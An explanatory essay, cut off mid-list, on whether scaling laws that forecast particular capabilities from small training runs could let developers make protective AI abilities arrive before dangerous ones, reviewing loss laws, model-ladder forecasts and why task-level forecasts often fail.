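# Using Scaling Laws for Particular Capabilities to Steer AI Development

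## What steering by capability forecasts would require

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates an AI model's performance to its size, the amount of its training data or the computation used to train it. Researchers fit these formulas to small models and use them to plan larger ones that cost more to train. The best-established scaling laws for language models predict a single quantity, the model's average error in predicting text. A more ambitious use would be to predict particular abilities, such as writing software or answering medical questions, and to use those predictions to guide which abilities a model gains and in what order.

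### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. It reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and broadest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means better predictions.

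Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. It includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which an automatic process rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, which makes the reward easy to compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The standard scaling law covers neither, because it describes only pretraining.

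Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to process it, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to compute how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, therefore took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

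Developers measure what a trained model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has exam-style questions in 57 subjects with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Abilities measured this way are called downstream capabilities, to distinguish them from the training loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use, which it attributes to outdated tests, narrow tasks and models that have seen the questions in training. Because a capability forecast is in practice a forecast of a benchmark score, these problems affect it too.

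### The standard loss law

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to the loss of language models. The version now in widest use comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

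E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. Most sentences can continue in more than one way, so no model can drive the loss to zero. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, because even a perfectly trained model with N parameters does worse than the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, because the model trains on only a sample of text for a limited number of steps. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

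Some of the constants in the 2022 paper were far off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and that rounding the exponents had added to the error. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, where the original fit had B = 411 and β = 0.285. For Chinchilla, the corrected values give a loss of 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or about 1.97 when the terms are added before rounding. Returns diminish smoothly, with ten times as many parameters cutting the size penalty by a little more than half and leaving the other two terms unchanged.

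For a fixed compute budget, the law also implies a best ratio of training data to model size. The corrected constants put it at about 20 tokens per parameter (the uncorrected ones implied about 70), and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original guidance holds under various perturbations of the analysis. Developers now often depart from this ratio on purpose, because a small model trained for a long time is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B.

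The formula is less accurate at such extremes. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors to adding the two penalties, which assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. The paper found a small interaction between them and accounted for it by raising the sum of the penalties to an additional fitted exponent. This reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on three held-out runs larger than any used in the fit. A 5% error matters because, at Chinchilla's scale, the two penalties together make up only about 8% of the loss, and they are the only part that training can reduce. Even so, loss is by far the easiest property of a future model to predict.

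### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic argued that overall loss falls predictably with scale, and that average performance across many tasks tends to follow it, but that a specific ability can appear abruptly and without warning. They compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can output, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall average changes slowly.

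Their evidence was three published cases. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. Versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored under 30% on MMLU below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. A family of Google models that write programs improved very little over two orders of magnitude in size, then went from 6% of attempts correct at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion. Someone who had seen only the small models' scores in each family would have had little reason to expect the large model's score.

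These cases are suggestive, but the evidence is limited. The step from 13 to 175 billion parameters is a factor of 13, and scores could change in many different ways between those sizes. Researchers also dispute how much of such emergence, a sharp rise in a score after little visible progress, comes from how the tests are scored. The cases do show that a good loss forecast can't replace a forecast of the ability itself.

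Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla had lower loss on every part of a large and varied collection of test texts. On MMLU it averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%, and it improved on 51 of the 57 subjects. It did worse on college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and moral scenarios, though some of that may be noise. Still, the model with lower loss did not score higher on every subject, and the scaling law for loss gives no way to predict that those four subjects would get worse.

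In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) note that researchers have observed a clean power law for code generation across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while many other abilities follow irregular curves. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) still call predictable scaling of downstream capabilities "elusive", but they identify a specific cause in multiple-choice tests and think it can be overcome.

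### The proposal and its four conditions

If researchers could forecast each capability separately, developers could choose the training data, amount of compute and post-training tasks so that the capabilities they want come sooner and dangerous ones come later or never. Defences might then be ready before the threats they are meant to counter.

Steering by capability forecasts requires four conditions. Developers must be able to forecast the capability from cheaper training runs. Some intervention must change that capability selectively. The intervention's effect must persist at the scale of the target model, the large model that the forecast is about. And whoever controls training must act on the forecast.

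How much cheaper the forecasting runs must be than the target run depends on the use. A forecast from a run that costs half as much as the target saves little money and gives little warning. Anwar and colleagues note that published tests of flexible scaling laws for single tasks extrapolated only to about twice the largest scale in the fit. They also cite a proposal from the wider scientific literature that a power law should hold over at least two orders of magnitude before anyone relies on it. Loss laws have come much closer to that standard. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP to estimate the best size for a model trained with nearly 200 times as much compute, and the model they built beat its predecessor.

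Selectivity is how much an intervention changes the intended capability compared with the others. Using more compute is not very selective, since it tends to raise most abilities together. Changing the balance between model size and data doesn't look like a promising way to favour one domain either, because when Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their analysis on computer code alone and on web text alone, the best balance came out nearly the same. The data mixture, meaning the shares of training text from each kind of source, is a more natural thing to adjust. Chinchilla's was 45% from a general web collection, 30% books, 10% from a second web collection, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. Raising the share of code would presumably improve coding, but developers would need experiments to find out whether it would improve only coding and what the model would lose in exchange.

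Researchers run most experiments on small models because they are cheaper, but the effect of a data change may not persist in larger ones. A change that doubles a small model's score might do nothing for a large model that would have learned the skill anyway. Later training can also overwrite the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Distillation could therefore give a model an ability that its developer had kept out of pretraining.

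The last condition is that developers are willing and able to act on the forecasts. Ganguli and colleagues argued that companies build larger models partly because predictable loss makes the investment less risky. Such a company may treat a forecast of a dangerous ability as a problem to manage after training, and train the model anyway. Control may also be split, since different developers sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development.

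It is possible to meet one condition, forecasting a capability or being able to change it, without meeting the other. A developer can remove hazardous text from a corpus without making a forecast, and a researcher can forecast a score precisely without having any way to change it.

### An invented example of order of arrival

Order of arrival means which of two capabilities reaches a set level first as training scales up. For example, a protective ability might be finding and repairing flaws in software, and a dangerous one writing working attacks on it. A model counts as having each ability once it reaches a benchmark score chosen for that ability, and nothing about the training recipe changes except its scale. In a made-up case, the protective ability needs 10^25 FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's compute, and the dangerous one needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

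As the developer trains larger models, the dangerous ability appears first, and the protective one appears only after a further 3.3-fold increase in compute. Now suppose that a new data mixture cuts the compute needed for the protective ability by a factor of five without changing the compute needed for the dangerous one. The protective ability then needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP and appears first. The table compares this with weaker or less selective interventions.

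| Intervention | Protective ability needs (10^24 FLOP) | Dangerous ability needs (10^24 FLOP) | Arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | Dangerous |
| Protective ability 2 times cheaper | 5 | 3 | Dangerous |
| Both 5 times cheaper | 2 | 0.6 | Dangerous |
| Protective 5 times cheaper, dangerous 2 times cheaper | 2 | 1.5 | Dangerous |
| Protective ability 5 times cheaper | 2 | 3 | Protective |

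If the intervention divides the compute needed for the protective ability by p and the compute needed for the dangerous one by d, the order in the table reverses only when p/d is greater than 10/3. A general improvement in training efficiency has p equal to d, so however large it is, it brings both abilities forward without reversing their order.

A forecast alone would not have reversed the order either. It would have predicted the dangerous ability at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the protective one at 10^25, but with the recipe fixed, the developer could only choose how much compute to use. No amount of compute yields the protective ability without the dangerous one. The developer could use the forecast to stop before 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which might be well worth doing, but the model would then lack the protective ability too. After the change of data, a model trained with between 2 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24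 FLOP has only the protective ability.

The developer still needs the forecast to know that the dangerous ability would otherwise come first, how strong an intervention to look for, and where to stop training. The forecast also has to be quite accurate, because the useful range of training compute spans a factor of only 1.5. If the dangerous ability really needed 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, it would still come first. If the intervention cut the compute needed fivefold in small models but only threefold at full scale, the protective ability would need 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and would arrive second. Even if every number is right, the developer has to hold training inside that range long enough to put the protective ability to use. A competitor who keeps the old data mixture would still get the dangerous ability at 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

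## Forecasting a task score from small training runs

The most controlled way to forecast a capability starts with a model ladder, a series of small models that share the larger target model's architecture and training data and differ from it only in scale. Researchers test every model in the ladder on the same benchmark, fit a curve to the scores, and extend the curve to the target's scale. Later they test the target and compare its score with the forecast.

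Some researchers fit the score directly to training compute (direct prediction), while others forecast a loss and then convert it into a score (two-stage prediction). With either method, forecasting is much easier from runs with a seventh of the target's compute than from runs with a thousandth, and the published error figures come from both extremes.

### GPT-4, Llama 3 and average scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known early forecast. It concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems that ask a model to write a short Python function. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that solve it. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted this formula:

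−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The left side falls towards zero as the pass rates approach 100%. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished and used only information from before training began, so it couldn't have adjusted the curve to match the result.

The GPT-4 Technical Report set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published the forecast for only the third-easiest group, and that forecast was very accurate. It reports that forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, with the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

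The formula takes the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. This is sensible for curve fitting, but it leaves out the problems that small models never solve, where a forecast of a new ability would be most useful. The average of the logarithms also differs from the usual benchmark score. A model with pass rates of 90% and 10% on two problems has an average pass rate of 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. Outsiders can't repeat the forecast because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training compute.

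The same report includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolation would have failed. Larger models had been scoring lower than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A thousandfold gap in compute may also be too large for most forecasts of this kind. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this on Pythia-12B, a public model trained with about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The paper repeatedly fitted a pass-rate curve to cheaper models, each time with a lower limit on their compute, and compared the forecast with Pythia-12B's actual result. The forecasts were useful when the limit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target. With lower limits, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. This finding is compatible with OpenAI's result, because it covers one model series on one benchmark and OpenAI had built its training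 system specifically to behave predictably across scales.

In 2024, Meta's developers forecast Llama 3's score on a benchmark in two stages, according to *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They first related training compute to the model's loss on the correct answer, then related that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve. They did this only for ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of grade-school science questions, and used only models with a compute-optimal balance of size and data. Bhagia and colleagues report that earlier work had needed at least 5% of the target model's compute.

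Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, forecast the average over many tasks. They trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three different web-based datasets. They then fitted the average share of wrong answers, Err, to the loss L on a held-out set of web text:

Err(L) = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very weak model, and k and γ set how quickly errors fall as the loss falls. Combined with a scaling law for the loss, the formula forecasts the error rate from compute. Forecasts made with a twentieth of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model came within 0.05% of its true average error over 17 tasks on one dataset, and within 3% on all three.

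The same procedure did badly on single tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted error rate was off by 26% on one dataset and by about 80% on the other two. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, it was off by 5% to 29%. Averaging across tasks presumably helps because misses in opposite directions partly cancel. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a training recipe is working, but steering requires forecasts of particular abilities.

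Even the average depended on having one fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues dropped their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the forecast error for the 6.9-billion-parameter target rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Forecasting loss took much less compute, and runs with less than a three-hundredth of a target's compute were enough to predict its loss to within 0.7%. The 17 tasks were also chosen because at least one 154-million-parameter model scored 10 points above chance on each, so the selection favoured abilities that appear in small models.

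### Two-stage prediction for single tasks

Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, set out to forecast scores on individual tasks with much less compute. They made forecasts for two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The team trained each size on one, two, five and ten times the compute-optimal amount of data, which made 16 models. Training all 16 took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the 7B target, 1.3% of the compute used for the 13B target, and just under 1% of the two combined. The largest run in the ladder used about 1.25% of the 7B target's compute and about 0.5% of the 13B target's.

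The first stage uses the standard loss law, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, but with L as a task loss. This is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the correct answer when given the question, divided by the answer's length in bytes. The researchers fit the constants separately for each task, using the final losses of the 16 models.

The second stage converts the task loss into accuracy:

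Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This is an S-shaped curve. A model guesses at random when its task loss is high and gets nearly everything right when its task loss is very low, and L₀ marks the middle of the transition. Here the team could use checkpoints saved during training as well as the finished models, so they had about 1,400 data points per task. The table lists Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts as percentages of questions answered correctly, with errors in percentage points.

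| Task | 7B forecast | 7B actual | Error | 13B forecast | 13B actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 85.3 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 3.7 |
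| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 77.2 | 87.2 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 52.7 | 63.8 | 11.1 |

The forecasts are within about 2 points on the first four tasks, which is impressive for so little compute, but they miss by an average of 6.9 points on the other four. For ARC-Challenge, the forecast for the 13B model was lower than the 7B model's actual score.

The ARC-Challenge forecast for the 7B model was wrong at both stages. The predicted task loss was 7.0% too high. Even with the true loss, the second formula gave an accuracy 7.6% too low, and the two errors together put the forecast 16.9% below the real score. On Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, the errors offset each other. The predicted loss was 4.3% too high and the second formula gave an accuracy 4.7% too high, so the final forecast was only 2.0% off. A close final forecast is therefore weaker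 evidence for the method than it appears, unless each stage is also accurate on its own.

Bhagia and colleagues measured how much each task's loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. Across ten tasks, larger fluctuations went with larger errors in converting loss to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7B target. This measurement takes little compute and can help a developer judge beforehand which forecasts to trust, but it is imperfect. ARC-Challenge had the largest error in the final forecast, though its fluctuation was only mid-range.

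The forecasts were less accurate when the ladder used less compute. The relative error on MMLU for the 7B target was 1.3% with the whole ladder and about 12% with runs totalling a thousandth of the target's compute. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the forecasts more than training the small ones for longer.

The choice of loss also affected the accuracy of the predictions. When the team replaced the task loss with the loss on general web text, the relative error on ARC-Challenge for the 7B target fell from 16.9% to 1.4%, but on HellaSwag it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. The team could make this comparison only because it had the targets' real scores, which a developer planning a new model won't have when choosing a loss.

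Two features of the setup limit how far these results generalise. The team left out two benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, because the ladder models' scores on them did not rise steadily with scale. They also took the full answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its response to each question. Many published scores instead use a format in which the prompt lists all the options and the model picks a letter, which small models cannot do. According to the paper, that ability appears only at several billion parameters, well above the size of the largest model in the ladder.

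### Direct prediction from compute

At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argued that the intermediate loss is unnecessary. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Their basic law has only two constants for each benchmark:

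−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the score as a fraction between 0 and 1. With little compute, the right side is large and Q is close to zero. As C grows, Q rises, steeply at first and then more slowly as it nears 1, so the law produces an S-shaped curve without a separate formula for one. The law closely resembles OpenAI's formula, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score, while OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the scores on individual problems.

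The law assumes that a weak model scores zero, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests. For these the team first rescales the score:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

Scores were rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. If guessing yields 25%, a score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.20. The guessing score for each benchmark was found by training ten tiny models and averaging their results. Runs that scored less than 5 points above chance were dropped because such scores are mostly noise.

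For the main test, they fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP at a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, then forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was smallest on SciQ, a science quiz, at 0.5 points, and largest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, at 5.6. On the two programming benchmarks, it was 1.7 points for HumanEval and 1.5 for LBPP, but LBPP scores were so low that 1.5 points was 13% of the score.

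The researchers compared this law with a more flexible one, which has six constants and allows the trend to bend at some scale. The flexible law had a slightly higher average error, 2.5 points, but was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The evidence for the simpler law is thus that it avoids large misses.

Krajewski and colleagues also fitted two-stage methods to their own data. The direct law's forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average, and those of the two-stage methods by 4.4 and 4.7. (The direct law's average differs slightly between the paper's two comparisons.) They attribute the gap to compounding errors, since any error in the forecast loss passes into the second formula and can grow there. A closer fit to the small runs did not guarantee a better forecast. On ARC-Challenge, the S-shaped two-stage method fitted the small runs better than the flexible direct law did,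 but forecast the large ones worse.

Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two stages into a single formula, the forecasts for the 7B target got worse on four of eight tasks, including MMLU, where the relative error rose from 1.3% to 5.6%. The fit broke down on CommonsenseQA. But they had to fit the merged formula's seven constants to only 16 finished models, because without a separate second stage they could no longer use the 1,400 checkpoints. A law with two constants is much easier to fit. However, Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 6.7, and Bhagia and colleagues by a factor of 80 to 200. The Apple results don't show that the direct law would hold over that distance.

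The two teams also trained their models differently. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute determines both size and data, but OLMo 2's developers trained far past the compute-optimal amount of data. Two models can have the same compute and different abilities, as Gopher and Chinchilla did. Krajewski and colleagues handle this with a version that separates the two:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

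The test runs were either larger than any run used for fitting or had a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, up to 160. The forecasts for these runs were off by an average of 1.8 points, about twice the error on the runs used for fitting.

The law has several acknowledged limits. The fits are unstable below a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. The law is empirical, with no theory to explain why it fits. In its basic form, it assumes that enough compute would bring any score to 100%, although benchmarks contain questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. It covers only pretraining, and each curve holds for only one data mixture. For example, models trained on general web text alone stayed near chance on code and mathematics.

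### Repeated attempts and longer prompts

For programming and mathematics, a user can let a model try several times and keep an answer that passes a test. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

Krajewski and colleagues extend their law to cover both training compute and the number of attempts:

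log(−log Q(C, k)) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k

In this form α is negative, because −log Q falls as compute rises. The last term makes the benefit of extra attempts depend on training compute, and on HumanEval extra attempts helped larger models more. The team fitted the formula to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP with up to 32 attempts, and the formula's average error outside that range was 2.8 points. The training compute needed to reach a capability therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed. If the threshold is a 50% chance of success, a model that falls short with one attempt may pass with twenty, so a forecast used for steering has to include the number of attempts it assumes.

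The score also depends on the prompt. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) model it in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* as the product of two terms, one that rises with training compute and one that rises with the amount of relevant text in the prompt. Both terms level off, and a penalty lowers the score when the prompt is longer than the model can handle. They fitted this formula to results from twelve versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using prompts with up to 511 worked examples.

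For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the forecasts were within about 3 points on arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. They were less accurate for another model family, where Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher on common-sense reasoning than the formula predicted. The models used to fit the formula covered only a twofold range of compute, so the results are better evidence about the effect of prompts than about the effect of scale.

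### Learned curves and weighted losses

All these methods assume that one simple formula suits every task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) reject that assumption in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* because scores on some tasks improve steadily with training, while others level off or get worse. Instead, they trained a small neural network to forecast scores, using data from 144 public training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks at many checkpoints.

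The network predicts a model's scores over the last 80% of training from the model's scores over the first 20% and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 words of ordinary text. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from loss. The S-shaped curve had an advantage in this comparison, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from the earlier scores, and the rest came from the probabilities of individual words.

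The network also predicts a range of likely scores. The range meant to cover the middle 80% of outcomes contained 77.6% of the real scores. Most methods report only a single number, and Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of such ranges as a gap in their own work. In predicting which of two training runs would finish with the higher score, the network was right 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

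However, this is a different kind of forecast because it needs the first fifth of the target's own training run. By then, the developer has already chosen the data and paid for part of the compute. A developer could use it to predict a capability with four-fifths of the run left, early enough to stop. It doesn't help much with choosing the recipe, except by letting the developer cut short trial runs that look unpromising. The tests also covered only tasks with a simple accuracy score, not tasks in which the model writes code or long answers.

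Another approach keeps the formula and changes the loss. An ordinary loss gives every token equal weight, but predicting the result of a calculation is probably better evidence of reasoning ability than predicting a comma. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing et al., 2025) therefore gives each token a separate weight for each benchmark. A small language model with an added scoring layer produces the weights. The researchers compute the weighted losses of many existing models, fit an S-shaped curve from weighted loss to benchmark score, adjust the scoring layer to reduce the curve's errors, and repeat. For a benchmark of reasoning problems, the largest weights went to tokens that a model can predict only by reasoning from the earlier text.

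The paper derives the weights from smaller models in several families and tests them on larger ones. Its mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 4 points on MMLU with the weights and 15 with the ordinary average loss. On GSM8K they were about 8 and 27 points, respectively. On HellaSwag the ordinary loss did slightly better, with a typical error of 5.6 points against 6.7.

The loss on correct answers, the type of measure that both Meta and Bhagia and colleagues used, did worst on all six benchmarks. Ge and colleagues suggest that this loss reflects differences in the families' training data. If so, the result isn't evidence against using it in a ladder, where every model is trained on the same data. Ge and colleagues' own method addresses only the second stage of a forecast. It takes the large model's weighted loss as an input, so a developer forecasting the score of a model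 that doesn't exist yet would still have to predict that loss from small runs.

### From a small score error to a large timing error

Most of these papers report how far a forecast misses the score at a given amount of compute. Steering by the order in which capabilities arrive instead requires forecasting how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. A small error in the predicted score can correspond to a very large error in the predicted compute.

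In a hypothetical example, a benchmark gives no credit for guessing and follows Krajewski and colleagues' law exactly. One small model trained with 10^20 FLOP scores 0.20, and another trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 0.35. The developer wants to know how much training compute a model will need to score 0.80.

With natural logarithms, −log 0.20 is 1.609 and −log 0.35 is 1.050. A tenfold increase in compute therefore divided −log Q by 1.53, so α is log₁₀(1.53), or 0.186. At the target score, −log 0.80 is 0.223, so −log Q has to fall by a further factor of 4.70. That takes about 3.6 more tenfold increases in compute (log₁₀(4.70)/0.186). Starting from 10^21 FLOP, the model reaches 0.80 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

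Now change only the second score, by 2 points in either direction.

| Score at 10^21 FLOP | α | Compute needed for a score of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.209 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.35 | 0.186 | 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 0.33 | 0.162 | 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

Measuring a score of 0.33 instead of 0.35 multiplies the answer by almost five, and the answer varies by a factor of 16 between scores of 0.33 and 0.37. The curves in the two lower rows still forecast similar scores. At 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, one gives 0.80 and the other 0.75.

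Some of this comes from the length of the extrapolation. The two small runs are one order of magnitude apart and the target is more than three and a half orders of magnitude beyond them, so a small error in the slope can produce a large error in the forecast. The rest comes from the curve being nearly flat at high scores. On the middle curve, raising the score from 0.35 to 0.37 takes 1.3 times as much compute, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.82 takes 1.9 times as much. It is therefore easier to predict when a model will reach a threshold on the steep part of the curve than one near the top.

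An error of 2 points in a small model's score is realistic for some benchmarks. For the largest of Bhagia and colleagues' small models, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had a standard deviation of 1.9 points over the last ten checkpoints. On MMLU, which has over 14,000 questions, it was 0.1 points. Training more small models, averaging scores over neighbouring checkpoints and using larger tests all reduce the noise. None of these helps if the true curve departs from the formula beyond the scale of the largest small run.

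Krajewski and colleagues' average error was 2 points. On the middle curve, at a score of 0.80, an error of that size corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 in compute. Their 5.6-point error on GSM8K would correspond to a factor of between 4.6 and 7. In the earlier invented example with a protective and a dangerous ability, the useful range of training compute spanned a factor of only 1.5, so even the average error would be too large to steer by. If the compute used in a developer's largest training run grew fourfold each year, the two lower rows of the table would be more than 13 months apart.

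Predicting which of two abilities will appear first requires a forecast for each. If both forecasts are off in the same direction by a similar factor, perhaps because the large run trains less efficiently than the small ones did, the predicted order still holds. If their errors are independent, they can add up and reverse the order. In the earlier example, the dangerous ability came first, and the other needed 3.3 times as much compute. When either forecast can be off by a factor of five, that gap is too small to show which ability will come first.

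## Why forecasts from small runs fail

A small measurement error can make a forecast's timing wrong even when a task follows the fitted formula exactly. Many tasks don't follow it, and scores on some stay flat, fall, or jump without warning as models grow. Researchers disagree about how much of this reflects what the models have learned and how much comes from the tests. If the tests are the cause, a developer can fix the problem by measuring more carefully.

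### How often tasks scale predictably

Gadre and colleagues' most accurate forecast covered an average over 17 tasks on which small models already did fairly well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the same models, taking each of the 46 tasks in the data separately. They checked whether the scores on each task followed a simple curve, such as the exponential one that Gadre and colleagues had fitted to the average. Such a curve becomes a straight line after a change of scale, which makes it easy to extend to larger models. The scores followed a simple curve closely on 18 tasks (39%). Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 into five patterns.

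| Pattern | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It rises over part of the range and falls over another part |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but with so much scatter that the slope is uncertain |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays low, then climbs along an S-shaped curve |

The 39% figure describes one collection of tasks and is not a general success rate for forecasting. It also counts a breakthrough as a failure, although Bhagia and colleagues routinely fitted S-shaped curves. A breakthrough task becomes predictable once some of the small models have reached the rising part of the curve. Inverse scaling can also look orderly, but extrapolating it is risky. GPT-4, for example, reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

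Even a close fit can mislead, because it depends on the text used to measure the loss. Researchers who compare training corpora have to measure every model's loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that also includes books and source code. The task was CoQA, a set of conversational questions. The RedPajama models reached better scores sooner when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models did when it was measured on text in 100 programming languages.

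Both comparisons used the same models and the same CoQA scores. The reversal probably occurred because training on source code lowers the loss on source code without helping conversation as much, so the RedPajama models' scores look poor for their loss. A developer who wanted to favour conversational ability could have picked either corpus, depending on a choice unrelated to conversation.

Two studies of the same task can also disagree. Lourie and colleagues set Gadre and colleagues' results beside those of a second team, Magnusson and colleagues, who had trained models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters on some of the same corpora. To put both on one scale, they measured the loss of 200 of the second team's checkpoints on C4. They highlight three of the ten shared tasks on which the trends differed:

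- CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second. The teams used different model designs and prompts, and a different number of answer options for this task.
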